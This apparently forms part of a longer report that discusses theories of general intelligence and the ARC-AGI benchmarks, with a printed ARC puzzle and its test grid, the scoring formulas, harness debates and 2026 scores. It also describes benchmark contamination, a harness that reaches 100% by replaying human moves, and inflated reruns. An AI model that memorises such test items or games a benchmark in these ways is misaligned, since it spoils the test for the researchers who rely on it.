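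Wolpert warns that we can't tell which method suits the world just from knowing that it isn't uniformly random. In the three-bit example, a world that favoured 010 and 101 would be just as regular, but repeating the second bit would do badly there. A learner needs a prior that fits the regularities it will meet.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that neither experience nor evolution can supply the first prior. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule that assigns one of 19 outputs to each of 19 inputs. Every day brings a new input, and creatures that give the wrong output die. After three days, all the survivors handle the first three inputs correctly. But if the original population contained every possible rule in equal numbers, only one in 19 survivors will get the fourth input right, which is no better than chance. Selection helps with new inputs only if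 some rules were more common than others from the start. In real biology, chemistry may have provided this bias, because simple mechanisms form more easily than complicated ones.

Like Solomonoff, Ebtekar and colleagues propose a bias towards short programs, but they measure length relative to all the information the learner already has. They prove that another predictor can beat this one only to the extent that the other predictor already contains information about the data. This is a good answer to the objection that simplicity depends on an arbitrary choice of language, because the learner's existing information now determines the language. But no computer can carry out the method exactly, and learners with different information will still start from different priors.

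Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that many standard methods take their assumptions as a separate input. The same statistical procedure can predict rents or rainfall once someone specifies a suitable model, so a procedure can be very general even though each use of it is not. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) draws the stricter conclusion that any claim of general learning presupposes some distribution of tasks. This seems right, and it means that a claim of generality always has to specify the range of tasks it covers. A system can be general over the problems that arise in our world without being general over all possible tables of numbers, almost all of which have no pattern to learn.

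### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't remember enough possible lines of play.

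Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he said that the human brain approximates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and that such a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess.

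Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, their limited time, memory and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

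The Turing-machine argument is the weakest part of Hassabis's case. An old home computer with enough extra memory can also run any program, but somebody has to write the program first. Learning is harder, and no program can learn everything computable. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, another program can generate a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the prediction. The predictor gets every bit of this computable sequence wrong, however long it runs.

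LeCun's standard is so strict that nothing could meet it. The chess example shows only that machines beat people at one game, and people wrote the programs that did so. Hassabis's point about the invention of chess is more relevant, because it concerns how far people can go beyond the tasks that evolution prepared them for. Neither man denies that people adapt well to many new tasks or that they have limits, so much of the dispute is about the word "general". How far people can adapt is a factual question that the no-free-lunch theorems can't answer.

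Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the field's goal with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", the ability to learn to outperform people at any task people can do and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, because a system with limited resources can devote less to each task as the number of tasks grows. They therefore think that one AI should predict protein structures and a different one should fold laundry.

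Their proposal resembles Chollet's measure without the human benchmark, but they don't define which tasks count as useful, so somebody still has to choose the range of tasks. The argument for specialists also holds only when tasks compete for resources. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help if the tasks share structure, and Goldblum and colleagues note that a single type of neural network has replaced many designs made for particular fields. But engineers can train the same type of network separately for each job, so its wide use doesn't settle the matter.

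### What the g factor measures

Psychologists have used "general intelligence" in a different sense for more than a century. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) traces this sense to Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A single number for each person, g, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. Values of g from quite different sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and g helps predict educational attainment and job performance.

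Some psychologists have concluded that g reflects one underlying capacity, such as mental energy or processing speed. But, as Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916, the same pattern could appear without any such capacity. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated skills of equal importance, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will share 25 skills on average, so their scores will have a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5, entirely because of this overlap. Another theory is that abilities help each other develop. For example, a child who reads well learns more words and then finds other subjects easier.

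Whatever explains it, g describes differences among people, so an ability that everyone had to the same degree would contribute nothing to it. If everyone on an island had identical mental abilities, g would have no differences to summarise, even though the islanders might all be able to learn navigation, medicine and law. LeCun and Hassabis could therefore agree on every finding about g and still disagree about whether human intelligence is general.

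### One core capacity

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argued in 2023 that general intelligence is a single capacity that a system either has or lacks. The argument starts from the fact that the world has many levels, each with its own rules. A ball doesn't behave like its particles, and a market doesn't behave like a single trader. No mind can track every particle, so minds have to work with simplified descriptions of each level, and they can't know in advance what the next level will be like. Ruthenis concludes that a capable mind needs a mechanism that can represent any kind of structure and make plans with it. People seem to have one, because they can work out a strategy for a new game from its rules before playing it.

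Ruthenis compares this to the line between computers that can run any program and simpler devices that can't. If general intelligence has a similar threshold, AI abilities should jump soon after training produces the mechanism. The jump may not be immediate, because the new mechanism could have little influence within the system at first. Similarly, modern humans lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before they built civilisations.

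The comparison with computers is also the easiest part of the argument to challenge. The threshold for running any program is very low, and computers passed it decades ago without becoming intelligent. Ruthenis replies that the mechanism must also use new ideas in planning. But one planner may handle more complicated ideas than another, or handle them more reliably, so it isn't clear why this ability should be all-or-nothing. The theory is also hard to test because, as Ruthenis concedes, a system with enough learned methods could look from the outside much like one with the core capacity.

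Bakshi (2026) takes the opposite view in *What General Intelligence Requires* and lists 23 separate requirements, which implies that no single advance could produce general intelligence. Even if the list is right, progress could still look sudden, because a system that needs all 23 and has 22 might change dramatically when it gains the last one.

### A matter of degree

Yudkowsky and Soares think that generality comes in degrees and is not all-or-nothing. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, they point out that a peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the sea, but neither could survive in the other's environment. People have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in machines they designed, though their ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. There are also intermediate cases.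 Mice can learn, but much less than people can. AlphaGo's methods worked for more games than Deep Blue's, but for far fewer tasks than a person can learn.

"More general" has a clear meaning only when one system's range includes the other's. If one system can learn law and chemistry, and another can learn chemistry and carpentry, somebody has to decide how much law and carpentry count before ranking the two systems. Yudkowsky and Soares have no formula for this, and their examples are persuasive mainly because the gaps between the systems are so large that almost any reasonable choice of tasks would rank them the same way.

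On this view, the range of things AI systems can learn should widen step by step, but the practical effects could still arrive abruptly. If each problem a system solves allows it to solve r more on average, and r is below 1, one initial success leads to a total of 1/(1 − r) solved problems. The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when r is 0.8 and 10 when r is 0.9, and it grows without limit as r approaches 1. A smooth improvement in the underlying ability would therefore look like a sudden breakthrough, so a sudden jump in what AI can do would not show that Ruthenis is right.

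### No single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, agree that generality is a matter of degree but deny that it can be measured on a single scale. Their definition of general intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they see no neutral way to weight the many possible goals and environments. They say one model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56 while another, equally plausible, gives a very different figure. People do well in the environments they are used to, but they can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human-like patterns of ability "familiar" and AI's patterns "strange", since AI systems have a different structure and history.

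Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, object to the idea that a hidden property called intelligence explains a model's performance. They compared language models' scores on two ARC-AGI tests with users' preferences between the models' answers, and found that people did not always prefer the higher-scoring model. They would measure generality directly, by performance across a stated distribution of tasks. The result could still be a single number, but it would apply only to that distribution.

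They also propose a second measure, based on how a system's success varies with task difficulty. Generality is 1 divided by the spread of the system's successes along the difficulty scale, so a system whose successes are scattered scores lower than one that handles the easy tasks and then fails. But a system that solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none beyond scores about 1.22, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 4 scores only 0.43, even though it can do everything the first can and more. The measure therefore makes sense only alongside a separate measure of how difficult the solved tasks are.

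The best evidence against the many-dimensional view is that AI systems' abilities are strongly correlated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. If models that are better at one task are usually better at others, the weight given to each task matters much less, and it doesn't matter at all when one system is better at every task.

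This factor has the same weakness as g, because a correlation doesn't identify its cause. The scores could be correlated because newer models tend to improve on everything at once and learn from similar data. Krakauer also found signs that the correlation may be weakening. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, one factor explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to train models for step-by-step reasoning, it explained 64%. Four models are too few to establish a trend. Even a strong correlation among language models is little help in comparing them with people, whose strengths may follow a different pattern.

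Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI abilities to arrive unevenly. A system could become superhuman at many tasks while remaining worse than most people at others, without ever going through a stage where its abilities matched a typical person's. They also expect even the most capable systems to make some mistakes that few people would. If so, a single absurd error and a high IQ test score are equally weak evidence about whether a system is generally intelligent.

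## How is the handling of novelty tested, and how have AI systems scored?

The best-known direct test of how AI systems handle novelty is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games that Chollet started in 2019. AI systems needed about five years to do well on the first version. On the third, released in March 2026, the top score rose from below 1% to 99.9% in just over five months. But the model that reached 99.9% scored only 62.7% when the software running the test didn't preserve its reasoning between moves, and people disagree about which figure is right.

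### An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle

In the first version, the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of every example pair into the second, then apply it to a test grid.

One of the published puzzles has five pairs. In one pair, the first grid is three squares by three, with three yellow squares, and the second is nine by nine. Here Y stands for yellow and a dot for black:

```
Y . Y        Y . Y . . . Y . Y
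. . .   →    . . . . . . . . .
. Y .        . Y . . . . . Y .
             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . Y . Y . . .
             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . . Y . . . .
```

The rule is to divide the large grid into nine blocks, one for each square of the small grid, and to put a copy of the small grid in every block whose square is coloured. In this pair, three blocks contain copies. If the rule were to enlarge the picture, those blocks would be solid yellow. The other four pairs show different shapes in other colours, and they fit the same copying rule.

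The test grid is orange:

```
O . O
O . O
O O .
```

The input grid has six orange squares, so the answer contains six copies of it, with 36 orange squares in total. The solver has to get all 81 squares right, because a nearly correct answer gets no credit.

The rule is short, but the solver doesn't know in advance what kind of rule to look for. One puzzle might depend on counting shapes, and another might depend on extending a line until it hits a wall. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve such a puzzle. They need only core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, and no schooling.

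### Hidden questions and human baselines

A model may have trained on the answer to any published puzzle, so ARC Prize publishes some puzzles for practice and holds others back for scoring. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set. These models run on the companies' own computers, so ARC Prize has to send the puzzles there, with a small risk that they leak. It uses a fully private set for a yearly contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions.

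Contest entries run without internet access, so they can't send the puzzles to GPT or Claude. ARC Prize also requires winners to publish their code. Entrants have a tight computing budget, $50 for 120 puzzles according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. Contest scores and commercial models' scores therefore come from very different kinds of system, even on the same version of the test.

ARC Prize also checks that people can do the tasks. For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, it recruited more than 400 people with no training in the puzzles. Two to ten of them attempted each task, and *ARC Prize 2025* concludes that people can solve all the tasks. For the games in ARC-AGI-3, ten members of the public try each game once, and ARC Prize considers the game for inclusion only if at least two of them complete every level.

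Reports often summarise this by saying that humans score 100%. This means that each game was solved by some of the people who tried it, not that a typical person would solve them all. A game may qualify even if eight of the ten players failed. The players were members of the public in San Francisco, who were paid $115–140 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each game they solved.

### From hand-written operations to o3

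The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying different combinations of simple hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. The developers had therefore done much of the thinking themselves, as Evans had for his ANALOGY program in the 1960s. Similar programs got the top scores for another three years.

Larger language models didn't help much at first. They had learned from more text, but they didn't adapt to the puzzle in front of them. The methods that worked did some of their learning during the test. In "test-time training", for example, a system trains briefly on the example pairs of the puzzle it is solving. This became the leading technique in the 2024 contest, during which the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024).

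In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles. With about 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%. The contest's Grand Prize required 85%, but o3 was not eligible. OpenAI had included public ARC puzzles in the training data, so the hidden puzzles were new to o3 but their format was not. ARC Prize regards o1 and o3 as the first systems based on language models to show any fluid intelligence.

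### Harder puzzles

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids, but its puzzles take more steps. The solver may have to apply several rules in order, or treat a shape as a symbol whose meaning can be learned only from the examples. For instance, the colour of one corner square might decide which of two rules applies to the rest of the grid. People need about 300 seconds on average, ten times as long as for the first version.

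Scores fell sharply. A team from the chip company NVIDIA won the 2025 contest with 24.03%, at about $0.20 per puzzle. The team generated many artificial puzzles, trained a small model on them, and then used test-time training on the real ones. Commercial systems scored higher but cost far more. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45% at $77.16 per puzzle. The company Poetiq then reached 54% at $30.57 per puzzle, about 150 times the NVIDIA team's cost.

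A year later, contest entries could match results that only costly commercial systems had achieved before. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen had scored 91.25% on the private puzzles (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Four teams passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

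*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the contest's public leaderboard. Several copies of an openly available language model separately write small programs to transform the grids and test those programs on the examples. Another process then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder had to compress the model heavily to run it on the contest's hardware, and credits the score to the combination of many such choices.

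Much simpler methods solve some of the puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a program that uses no neural network and searches for short rules that fit the examples. It solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard.

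By early 2026, ARC Prize believed that the largest companies' models had in effect been trained for both versions. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC files use these numbers for those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. A company could also have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times.

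The colour numbers are good evidence that Gemini 3 had trained on ARC material, but weaker evidence that it was deliberately trained for the test, since people have published and discussed the puzzles online for years. Either way, keeping individual questions secret no longer ensured that the kind of question was unfamiliar to the model. For the next version, ARC Prize changed both the format and how much of it companies could see.

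### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. The games are turn-based, so the player can think for as long as it likes between moves.

Suppose the screen shows a small red block, a blue frame and some grey tiles. The player presses a key and the red block moves one step, which reveals what that key does. After the block crosses a certain tile, its shape changes. The player can test whether the tile caused the change by crossing it again. The frame has a gap that would fit one of the shapes, so perhaps the aim is to give the block that shape and bring it to the gap. The player plans a route that crosses the tile the right number of times. If the level doesn't end when the block arrives, some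 part of this reasoning was wrong.

ARC Prize calls the four abilities involved exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. The earlier puzzles mainly tested modelling, because they gave the solver all the evidence and the goal at the start. In the games, the player has to use up moves to gather evidence.

The designers tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. Their practical check for novelty resembles the measures based on Kolmogorov complexity. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The check can detect similarities only between games that the designers thought to compare, but it is more exact than declaring a game new.

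They also ran programs that pressed keys at random, to make sure that luck wasn't enough to win. They aimed for random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The opening level of each game is exempt because it serves as a tutorial. In one public game, random play wins that level once in 355 attempts.

Only 25 of the games are public, and another 110 are hidden, half semi-private and half fully private. The hidden games are harder, and the designers deliberately made them unlike the public ones. ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, had about ten public puzzles for each private one, which gave developers plenty of practice material.

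### Counting actions

The score for ARC-AGI-3 is called relative human action efficiency. It compares the number of actions a system takes with the number a person takes on first meeting the same level. For one level,

S = [min(1.15, h / a)]²,

where a is the system's number of actions and h is the human baseline. To find h, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the one in the middle, or the slower of the middle two. If that person took 20 actions and the system took 40, the system earns (20/40)² = 25%. If the system took 200, it earns 1%.

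Squaring the ratio makes slow solutions count for very little, so a system can't score well by trying every possibility. Without the cap of 1.15, a system that found a two-action trick for a 20-action level would earn a hundred times the full score for that level. ARC Prize describes the maximum for a level as 115%, but the formula as printed applies the cap before squaring, which allows about 132%.

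Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, of which the system completes the first k, the score is

E = the smaller of (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n) and (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n),

with S = 0 for any level the system doesn't complete. The first fraction is a cap, so very fast play on early levels can't make up for missing the late ones. The overall result is the average of E over all the games.

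In a game with five levels, a system might match the human baseline on the first three, take 40 actions instead of 20 on the fourth, and never finish the fifth. The cap is then 10/15. The second fraction is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 7/15, which is below the cap, so the system scores about 47%.

The overall result therefore differs from the percentage of games solved. A score of 7.8% could come from a system that completes every level but takes about 3.6 times as many actions as people do, or from one that plays a few games very well and fails the rest. To save money, ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. This hardly affects the result, because finishing the level at that point would earn only 4%.

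### The scores in 2026

A language model only turns one piece of text into another. To play a game, it needs software called a harness, which sends it each new screen, stores what it should remember and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model write notes and carry them forward. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, using features that the model's provider offers. It shortens long histories by replacing older material with a condensed version (compaction).

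| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Opus 4.6 had the best result of the four models that ARC Prize tested at launch. The next models hardly improved on it. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, which is much higher but still very low for a model that had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics.

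GPT-6 Astra's results came out on 3 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* states that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That figure presumably comes from the runs with the provider adapter, since a system that did so on 96% of all levels would score far above 62.7%. ARC Prize also observed that the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a compact shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves.

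With the standard harness, the model scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort, for $48,090, and 62.7% at maximum effort, for $26,098. The maximum setting was cheaper because the model needed fewer actions and so made fewer requests. With the provider adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every effort level from medium to maximum.

Systems in the Kaggle contest, which run offline on much smaller hardware, also did well. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Frieder's system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without training on the test games. It saved confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files, so it could consult them after the earlier part of a game no longer fit in the model's context. No entry won the $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3.

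### Is memory part of the system?

ARC Prize gives every model the same short prompt and no tools, so that the test resembles one given to a person who arrives at its test centre with no knowledge of the games. If developers could write their own harness, they could build their knowledge of the games into it, and the score would partly measure the developers' intelligence. To show an extreme case, ARC Prize published a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that people made.

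Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with only three public games. It stores everything the model has seen and done, and lets the model search this record by writing code. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, the model scored 0% both with and without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this contrast as clear evidence that success with such a harness doesn't carry over to unseen games.

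The evidence is mixed. Neither game was among the three that the researchers had used, so the 97.1% suggests that the harness can help a great deal in a game its makers didn't design it for, while the 0% suggests that it doesn't always help. Both results also show that the model could perceive the grids and use the controls well enough to play at least one game almost as efficiently as a person, once it had better access to its own history.

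OpenAI took up the question of memory in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company says that GPT-5.6 Sol's low score had puzzled it, and it attributes the score to two features of the standard harness. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) describes these features in detail.

First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and insights that had led to them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model also lost its early observations.

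OpenAI turned on two settings available to any developer, reasoning retention and compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness. ARC Prize doesn't accept public-set scores as a measure of progress, because those games are easier and developers can study them. But OpenAI compared the same model on the same games, so the result is still good evidence of what the two settings did.

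The September results removed most of the remaining doubt because they came from hidden games, which OpenAI had no opportunity to prepare for. GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points from the provider adapter in these games. If the model hadn't been able to work out their rules and aims, keeping its reasoning would have given it little useful to remember.

Chollet's distinction between priors and experience helps settle much of the dispute. A harness that keeps what a model observed and concluded during a game preserves experience from the model's own play. If the harness also contains advice on how to explore grid games, it adds priors from the developers, and only this second kind of help makes the games less new to the system. People, too, keep their reasoning from one move to the next. A person who forgot it after every move and had only a few notes to go by would also play badly, and few psychologists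 would take the result as a measure of that person's ability to learn.

ARC Prize still has reasons to keep its standard harness. Each company's adapter works differently, and outsiders can't read the reasoning it preserves. A common setup lets people compare models from different companies under the same conditions. But those conditions affect some models more than others. Gemini 4 Argon is about 20 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness, but only 2.5 points behind with provider adapters. Most of the 20-point gap therefore probably reflects how well each model writes notes for its future use, which is a useful skill but a different one from working out an unfamiliar game.

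Other harnesses fall between memory and advice. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, introduced Schema in July. Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. It contains no rules for particular games, but the method for investigating them comes from its developers. Zeng and colleagues report about 99% on the public games with two Claude models, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the team used a stronger model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

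By September, GPT-6 Astra was building symbolic models of the games without any such instructions from ARC Prize. ARC Prize had predicted in its paper that companies would build the best general ideas from harnesses into their models, as they had done with step-by-step reasoning. So a method that counts as outside help one year may be part of the model the next.

Developers can also help a system through training, and this help is harder to detect. NVIDIA's winning system in 2025 got much of its skill from artificial puzzles that its developers had generated to train it. A model trained on artificial games in a similar way could use the standard harness and still benefit from its developers' foresight. A rule about the harness alone would not prevent this, so ARC Prize also relies on hidden games that differ from the public ones.

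### Testing invention

Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, targeting what the organisers call the "invention gap". Its tasks should require a system to create new ideas, whereas earlier versions could be solved by applying known ones. Case and Danger describe the target as open-ended innovation.

This novelty differs from that in the games, whose designers know how to win them. If the designers of ARC-AGI-4 know a good answer to each task, a system that finds it will have had an idea new to itself and its developers, but not to everyone. If they don't, they will need a way to judge ideas that nobody foresaw. Mathematicians can have a computer check a new proof line by line, but few other fields have anything comparable.

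## What do the scores and recent discoveries show about AI systems?

By late 2026, AI systems could master unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person and prove theorems that nobody had proved. They also failed more than half of the freelance projects in a test of paid work, and the models themselves retained nothing they learned from one job to the next. The scores are good evidence that these systems can handle some situations that are new to them and to their developers. They are much weaker evidence of how the systems do it, or how far the ability extends beyond games and proofs.

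### Practice on similar puzzles

The ARC-AGI scores may reflect practice. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the ARC contest limits the computing a program can use to find its answers but does not account for what went into training it. Some entrants in 2024 trained their programs on large numbers of artificial puzzles, which the paper treats as a sign of skill rather than intelligence. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), the highest-scoring contest systems of 2024 and 2025 trained on such puzzles. One public tool, RE-ARC, generates unlimited new examples of the rules in the ARC-AGI-1 training set, so a system can train on thousands of different grids that follow the same rule.

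If practice fully explained AI systems' scores, the scores should collapse when the puzzles change. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* compares seven systems that attempted both of the first two versions of the ARC puzzles. All seven did worse on the second version, with scores falling by 23% to 77% in relative terms. The second version is also harder for people, whose average accuracy falls from 76% to 60%, a relative drop of 21%. The smallest drop among the systems was therefore about the same as the drop for people, though the largest was far greater.

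Some researchers have tried to remove the advantage of pretraining on internet text by training very small models from scratch. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) treats the grids as images and reaches 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 with a model trained only on ARC data. The model in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by the blogger mvakde, reached 44% after an hour and a half of training on a single graphics card. Neither model was trained on internet text, so a good score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require a large store of human knowledge.

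An AI system may still need a lot of practice. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how researchers usually train one family of small models on 1,000 variants of each puzzle, made by changes such as swapping colours or rotating the grids. The training set includes the example pairs from the test puzzles, but not the test grids. This is legitimate learning, since people study the example pairs too, but people don't need a thousand variants. A recent model of this family, in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), scores 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 8.3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

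CompressARC, by Isaac Liao, is a purer case. ARC Prize reports that it starts from random settings, trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve, and gets 20% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles right. Practice on other puzzles therefore can't explain this score, and any priors the program has come from its design.

The best reply to the objection is that ARC Prize recorded a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI could not have trained the model on those games, but it could have trained it on other puzzle games. The result is therefore evidence that the model can adapt to new games, but not necessarily to a new kind of activity.

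### The right answer for an unintended reason

A correct grid doesn't show which rule the solver used, so Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute asked models to state their rules (Beger, Yi et al., 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). The group used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple puzzles built around ideas such as "inside and outside". They gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as grids of numbers that stood for colours, and classified the stated rules by hand.

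In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row, and o3 found this rule. The designers had assigned a number to each colour, and Claude proposed instead to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This fits the examples and gives the right answer, but it could fail if the same colours had different numbers.

About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini, and 19% of Claude's, came with rules that were unintended or wrong, compared with about 7% of people's. But the researchers couldn't classify the rules behind another 19% or so of people's correct answers. If all of those rules had been unintended, the human figure would have been about 26%, close to o3's. That assumption is extreme, and people probably did use the intended ideas more often, but the size of the gap is uncertain. People also saw coloured pictures rather than numbers,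 so they couldn't use rules that relied on sorting numbers.

Scores can also underestimate a model. When Beger and colleagues showed o3 the puzzles as images and let it run code, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%.

*PotARCin*, from the same group, tests whether newer models can use a puzzle's rule in other ways. The model has to write a program for the rule, judge whether new pairs of grids follow it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. Five models produced the right grid for 63–89% of 400 public puzzles, but succeeded at all five extra exercises for 21–58%. They succeeded at all five for 1–8% of 50 new puzzles written for the study.

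Part of this drop comes from requiring a solver to pass all five exercises. A solver with an 80% chance on each, independently, would pass all five only 33% of the time. The researchers checked that a colleague could produce the right grid for each new puzzle, but didn't test how often people complete all five exercises, so nobody knows how much of the drop is specific to machines. A follow-up test is easier to interpret. The researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five exercises and tried ten variations of the exercises for each. The model failed at least one variation on 15 of the 20, so it had often grasped a rule well enough to pass once but not to apply it reliably.

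There is also evidence that models form general ideas about the puzzles. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best openly available model they tested got 63.5% of the grids right. It did well at finding centres (83%) and badly at counting (33%). Every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles, which Mondorf and colleagues take as a sign of inconsistency.

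The same figure can support a more favourable reading. If a model had a 63.5% chance on every grid, independently of the others, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. The best result was evidently much higher, which suggests that the model had found a rule that worked on every grid for some puzzles. The researchers also found that models had similar internal representations of puzzles that involve the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, even when the rules were otherwise quite different. Puzzles that shared a broader idea, such as "inside and outside", didn't cluster in this way. The models therefore seem to form real abstractions, but not the ones the designers had in mind.

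Two small models the team trained from scratch got only 17.6% and 7.4% of the grids right. Broad training seems to help with new puzzles in a way that practice on the format alone doesn't.

None of these studies tested a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra, and its results on the hidden games are hard to explain by rules that happened to work. A player has to keep succeeding over several levels of a game, and one with the wrong rule soon sees a move fail. A coincidental pattern might produce one correct grid, but it is unlikely to produce a series of efficient solutions.

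### How much is engineering?

Engineering may also account for much of a high score. Many of the choices that Frieder credits for a top contest score have little to do with reasoning. Frieder removed parts of a language model with 176 billion parameters, stored much of the rest at three bits per number, and added a helper that drafts text in advance to save time. Some entries also used a version of the model retrained on records of earlier runs.

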